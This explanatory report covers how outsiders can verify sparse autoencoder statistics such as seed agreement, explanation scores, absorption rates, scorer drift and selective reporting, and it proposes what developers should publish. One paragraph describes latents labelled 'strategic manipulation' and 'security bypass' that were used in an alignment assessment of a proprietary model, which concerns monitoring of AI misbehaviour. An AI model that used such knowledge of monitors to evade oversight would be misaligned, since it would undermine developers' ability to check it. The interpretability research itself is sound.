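Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, calculated this baseline more exactly and compared dictionaries with it during training. For a small model that does arithmetic in 128 dimensions, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Agreement between runs was then still no better than for random dictionaries, but it kept rising for more than a thousand epochs and reached 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. For Pythia-410M, agreement eventually reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random value.

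The larger ratio doesn't mean that the Pythia dictionaries agreed more closely. In Pythia's 1,024 dimensions, the formula gives a random similarity of at most 0.13 for a dictionary of 8,192 latents, so even 4.5 times that would be below 0.6. Readers need the raw similarity to judge how closely the latents match, as well as the ratio to judge how far the agreement exceeds chance.

Training runs can agree more than chance predicts without having learned the same structure. When Liu revived dead latents by resampling, similarity between runs jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than to learned structure. A shared random seed can also make runs look alike. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the first Gemma Scope release started from the same seed, so similarities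 between those dictionaries may partly reflect their common start.

With different seeds, though, this check could detect the partly random dictionaries whose explanation scores were close to those of trained ones. In the soft-frozen version, a latent that starts at right angles to a feature can reach a cosine of at most 0.6 with it. If two such latents from separate runs both turned as far as possible towards the same feature, their cosine with each other would be about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, far below the 0.7 that counts as a match. Directions that recur at 0.7 or more across seeds are therefore good evidence that training found something in the activations.

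A latent that recurs across runs may still be wrong, because the pressure that causes absorption is the same in every run and could produce the same gaps each time. Latents with similar directions may also fire on different text. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training increased agreement between directions, while agreement on when latents fire and what they do lagged behind. It recommends reporting four things together: reconstruction, directional agreement relative to random dictionaries, agreement between activations on new text, and a test against known features or a practical task.

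## What can an outsider check in a published figure?

Anyone can download an open dictionary and count how often its latents fire. Reproducing its published explanation score is harder, because the score also depends on the test passages and on a scorer that may no longer exist. Outsiders usually can't recompute anything for a proprietary model's dictionary unless the developer gives them access.

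### What open releases include

Training a full set of dictionaries costs too much for most researchers outside industry, so Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models in *Gemma Scope*. For the second release, McDougall and colleagues published dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, with target L0 values from 10 to 150, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. At some layers they also released versions that differ only in random seed, so outsiders can measure agreement between runs without training their own dictionaries.

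McDougall and colleagues report L0, unexplained variance, the damage to the model's predictions, firing frequencies and explanation scores. The explanation scores are the hardest to check. They come from a version of detection, but the technical paper does not name the scorer. An outsider who runs a similar test and gets a different average can't tell whether either figure is wrong.

According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team trained with a version of the Matryoshka loss, partly because earlier work had found that it reduces absorption. The technical paper's evaluation does not include an absorption rate, so readers don't know how well this worked in Gemma Scope 2. They can measure the rate themselves because the weights are public.

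SAEBench is easier to check. Karvonen and colleagues published their code, the thresholds for their absorption test and the name of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Neuronpedia shows their results for more than 200 dictionaries, with principal component analysis as a baseline. It also keeps the December 2024 results as a separate release, so a reader can see how the absorption results for the ReLU design have changed since then.

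### System cards and legal requirements

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists sparse autoencoder latents among the interpretability tools it tried when assessing the model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the dictionary came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, at a snapshot from post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. Anthropic labelled some of its latents "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

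Such findings concern particular latents, so an average over the whole dictionary would support them only weakly. To judge whether a latent responds to manipulation, a reader needs its firing rate on ordinary text, its explanation score, and examples of both weak and strong activations. But outsiders could not recompute these figures, because Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available and most people cannot run text through the model or read its activations.

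The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the frontier AI laws of California and New York call for developers to document how they assess and limit severe risks. As adopted in 2025, none appears to require an explanation score, a dead fraction or any other dictionary statistic. A developer that relied on latents in a risk assessment might have to describe that evidence, but would largely decide which figures to include.

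### What an outsider needs for each figure

| Figure | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| L0, explained variance, dead and dense shares | The dictionary, activations for the same tokens, and the rule for excluding tokens |
| Loss recovered | All of the above, plus the ability to run the model |
| Splitting rate, projection-based absorption | The dictionary, activations for the labelled words, and the thresholds |
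| Absorption by switching latents off | All of that, plus the prompts and the ability to run the model |
| Agreement between seeds | The weights of both dictionaries and the matching rule |
| Explanation score | The dictionary, activations, sampled latents, descriptions, test passages with any marks, prompts, code version and scorer version |

The checks in the first row do not require the model itself. If a developer published a proprietary model's activations on a stated text, together with the dictionary, outsiders could recompute four of the most common statistics. The activation file would be about 164 gigabytes for ten million tokens, with 8,192 numbers per token at two bytes each. Outsiders would still have to trust that the activations came from the model in question, and the developer might worry about what the activations reveal.

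An outsider with the right model, dictionary and text could still get almost unrelated numbers because of one unreported setting. For example, language models usually read a special marker at the start of a text. When Chen recomputed latent activations for Neuronpedia's passages with this marker, they had a median correlation of 0.978 with the stored ones. Without it, the correlation was 0.082. The first real token then had an activation about 29 times the typical length, and it typically received 84% of the dictionary's total activation.

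The code version matters for the same reason. EleutherAI's scoring library has a setting meant to centre passages on the strongest activation, but since one update, switching it on has left them uncentred. A developer who reported only the setting's name and value could mislead readers about what the software did.

Scorers' individual answers are more useful than an average alone, because outsiders can use them to check the arithmetic. Chen obtained three different averages from Neuronpedia's records of 1,001 fuzzing runs. The displayed scores averaged 0.845, but the scorers' individual answers gave 0.838. A separate field, which records whether each answer was correct, gave 0.821 because it did not match the answers on 172 of 25,011 items.

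### When a scorer is no longer available

Gemini 2.0 Flash produced about half of those runs, and Google shut it down in June 2026. Its answers are still available, so anyone can recompute the averages. But nobody can run it on the same passages with different marks, or use it to score a new dictionary on the same scale.

Scores from a replacement scorer may be hard to compare with those from the original. The two main scorers in the stored runs judged the same passages, but Gemini averaged 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 0.812. When Chen replaced Gemini with Gemma 3 27B, so many replies were unreadable that only 386 of the 500 latents could be compared. A developer who changes scorers has to rescore the old dictionary with the new scorer before claiming that a new dictionary is better.

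Open-weight scorers can't disappear in this way, but rerunning one doesn't guarantee the same result. Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B locally on the passages it had already scored, and the average score was 0.861 instead of 0.812. The rerun used different software, and the scorer chose its answers partly at random. The effects of the random choices should largely average out over 500 latents, so an unrecorded difference in the set-up probably caused most of the gap.

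### What an auditor could add

An auditor with access to a proprietary model could recompute every figure in the table. The auditor could also choose which latents to score, which is a simple way to discover exclusions. Suppose a developer left out the 10% of latents that were hardest to describe. If the auditor draws 30 latents at random from the full dictionary, the chance of drawing at least one of the missing ones is

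$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 0.96$$

Checking the average takes more work. If scores vary between latents as much as they did for Pythia-160M, a random sample of 100 latents estimates the average to within about 0.026. An outsider could then detect a published average that is 0.05 too high, but not one that is 0.01 too high.

The public would still depend on the auditor's word. A developer could reduce this dependence by publishing a cryptographic hash of the dictionary, the text and the test passages before scoring. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so an auditor can later confirm that the files are unchanged. Chen hashed a set of new test items before scoring them, and plans to publish a hash of every input file. A hash can expose a later substitution, but it can't show whether the developer first tried several files and kept the ones that gave the best scores.

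### Better figures from the same dictionary

Suppose a developer runs the SAEBench explanation test twice and keeps the higher score for each latent. If the two scores differ only by independent, roughly bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(s_1, s_2)] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.56\,\sigma$$

Chanin's repeated runs implied a $\sigma$ of about 0.06 for a single latent, so the dictionary's average would rise by about 0.034. That is about twice Chanin's minimum reliable difference of 0.016, although the latents and their descriptions are no better. The average also rises if the developer writes two equally good descriptions of each latent and keeps the higher-scoring one. Scoring the chosen descriptions again on new passages would remove the gain.

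The choice of text can have an even larger effect. When van der Ben and colleagues ran the simulation test on Pythia-160M with four collections of text, the average score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71. Researchers who try several reasonable settings and report the one that worked best will publish figures that are too high, even if they don't mean to.

| Figure | Choice that improves it | Example |
|---|---|---|
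| Explained variance | Keep tokens with extreme activations | Qwen-2.5-7B: 99.96% overall, 67% outside the dominant direction |
| Dead share | Test on more text, or delete silent latents | A latent that fires once per 10 million tokens looks dead 90% of the time on a million tokens, but almost never on 100 million |
| Dense share | Raise the cutoff, or penalise frequent firing | No latents above 10% with an aggressive penalty |
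| Explanation score | Change the scorer | 0.812 with Llama, 0.864 with Gemini |
| Splitting rate | Raise the F1 threshold | A second latent must cover nearly 10% of a letter's tokens at 0.05, but only 2% at 0.01 |
| Absorption rate | Choose a dictionary with a higher L0 | 12.7% at an L0 of 22, 1.0% at 445 |

Exclusion rules can also change which latents an average covers, and a reader can't tell this from the average alone. Van der Ben and colleagues found that requiring exactly ten activating passages would remove 51% of the latents for Apertus-8B.

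When a release contains many dictionaries with different L0s, a developer can also choose which ones to quote. Karvonen and colleagues found that explanation scores tend to be better at a low L0 and loss recovered at a high L0. A developer who quoted the best explanation score from one dictionary and the best reconstruction from another would describe a dictionary that doesn't exist. But the trade-off is not always large. For the Gemma 3 1B dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues found that a higher L0 improved reconstruction without much effect on explanation scores.

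### Checklists and thresholds for explanation scores

The reporting checklist that van der Ben and colleagues propose covers the text, the selection of passages, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. It omits the scorer, which they kept fixed in their experiments. Gemini's score was 0.052 higher than Llama's on identical passages, which is a good reason to add the scorer to the checklist. The checklist should also include the code version and the number of latents that dropped out.

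One recommended way to measure stability is to repeat the test with new draws of passages. Scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance (a lift of at least 2). Passing is meant as a minimum condition for comparing dictionaries and does not guarantee that the scores are valid.

The threshold of 0.5 is demanding. None of the four scoring methods they tested reached it across draws on either model, and the highest value was 0.35. The threshold for lift is lenient. With 250 latents, two top-ten lists that share a single latent have an overlap of 1/19, and random lists have an expected value of about 10/490. The lift is then

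$$\frac{1/19}{10/490} \approx 2.6$$

The scores would pass even though nine of the ten latents had changed. Both thresholds also apply to individual latents, so a developer who publishes an average should report how much that average varied between runs.

### Four checks for cues in the test

A stable score may still come from cues in how the software built the test. Chen recommends four checks:

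1. Report the best score that a rule can get without the description, next to the scorer's own.
2. Cut passages so that the strongest activation can fall anywhere, and include the marker that opens a text.
3. Give non-activating passages the same pattern of marks as activating ones.
4. For simulation, report how much of the score comes from identifying the right tokens within a passage.

For the first check, Chen counts a score as evidence about a description only if it beats the best such rule and falls to that rule's level or below when the scorer reads another latent's description. For fuzzing, there is also a limit on how well any rule based on marks alone can do. If $p_+(m)$ and $p_-(m)$ are the shares of activating and non-activating passages with mark pattern $m$, the limit is

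$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m |p_+(m) - p_-(m)|\right)$$

Suppose 80% of activating passages have one mark and the rest have two, while every non-activating passage has two. The two kinds of passage then differ by 0.8 in the share with one mark and by 0.8 in the share with two, so a rule that counts marks can score at most 0.9. If both kinds have the same distribution of marks, the limit is 0.5. An outsider can calculate this limit without a language model, but needs the marks, which Neuronpedia does not store.

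The first check can reject a score that the scorer reached without a shortcut. Llama's stored fuzzing scores were far below those of the mark-counting rule, yet its average hardly changed when Chen removed the cue. Failing the check means only that the original test can't show whether the score depended on the cue. Repairing the passages and scoring again is better than discarding the result. Passing is not conclusive either, since researchers can compare a scorer only with the rules they have thought of.

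### Random baselines in practice

Korznikov and colleagues propose comparing a new dictionary with three partly random ones, but they do not specify how large a lead is enough. A badly trained baseline can also make any dictionary look good. For the frozen decoder, they recommend random directions drawn to match how the activations vary. In one set of JumpReLU runs, that version explained none of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, which is chance. A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions scored 0.685, the soft-frozen decoder 0.768 and the fully trained dictionary 0.798. The trained dictionary therefore beat the recommended frozen decoder by 0.30 but the soft-frozen decoder by only 0.03. The protocol guards against a misleadingly weak baseline only if the developer publishes the results for all three.

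Outsiders can run the protocol on open models. For a proprietary model they would need activations for hundreds of millions of tokens, so in practice the developer or an auditor would have to run it. Korznikov and colleagues have not tested the protocol on transcoders, which are related networks that approximate part of a model's computation and make up much of the Gemma Scope 2 release.

### What to publish with each figure

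These three proposals mainly concern explanation scores and comparisons with random baselines. The other statistics need their own supporting details.

| Figure | What to publish with it | What outsiders can then check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Text, excluded tokens, and whether the developer set the value | The average on the same or similar text | How many latents are active on a typical token |
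| Explained variance | Formula, excluded tokens, and the value outside any dominant direction | The percentage, and whether a few tokens determine it | How well the dictionary rebuilds activations on this text |
| Loss recovered | The model's loss with original, rebuilt and zeroed activations | The arithmetic, and the losses themselves if the model is open | How much of the model's predictive ability the reconstruction preserves |
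| Dead share | Number of live latents, tokens tested, cutoff and any deletions | The count on public text | How much of the dictionary goes unused on this text |
| Dense share | Full histogram, layer and any penalty on frequent firing | The share at any cutoff | How many latents fire often at this layer |
| Explanation score | Sampled and excluded latents, descriptions, marked passages, individual answers, prompts, code and scorer versions, repeated draws and baseline scores | The arithmetic, possible cues, and a rerun while the scorer exists | How well these descriptions predict firing in this test |
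| Splitting rate | Concepts, labelled words and threshold | The number of latents for each concept | Which of two dictionaries divides these concepts more finely |
| Absorption rate | Test version, thresholds, concepts, L0 and each concept's main latents | Which labelled words the main latents miss | How often general latents have gaps for these concepts |
| Agreement between seeds | Both dictionaries, their seeds, the matching rule and the value for random dictionaries | The agreement, from the weights alone | How much of the dictionary a second training run finds again |
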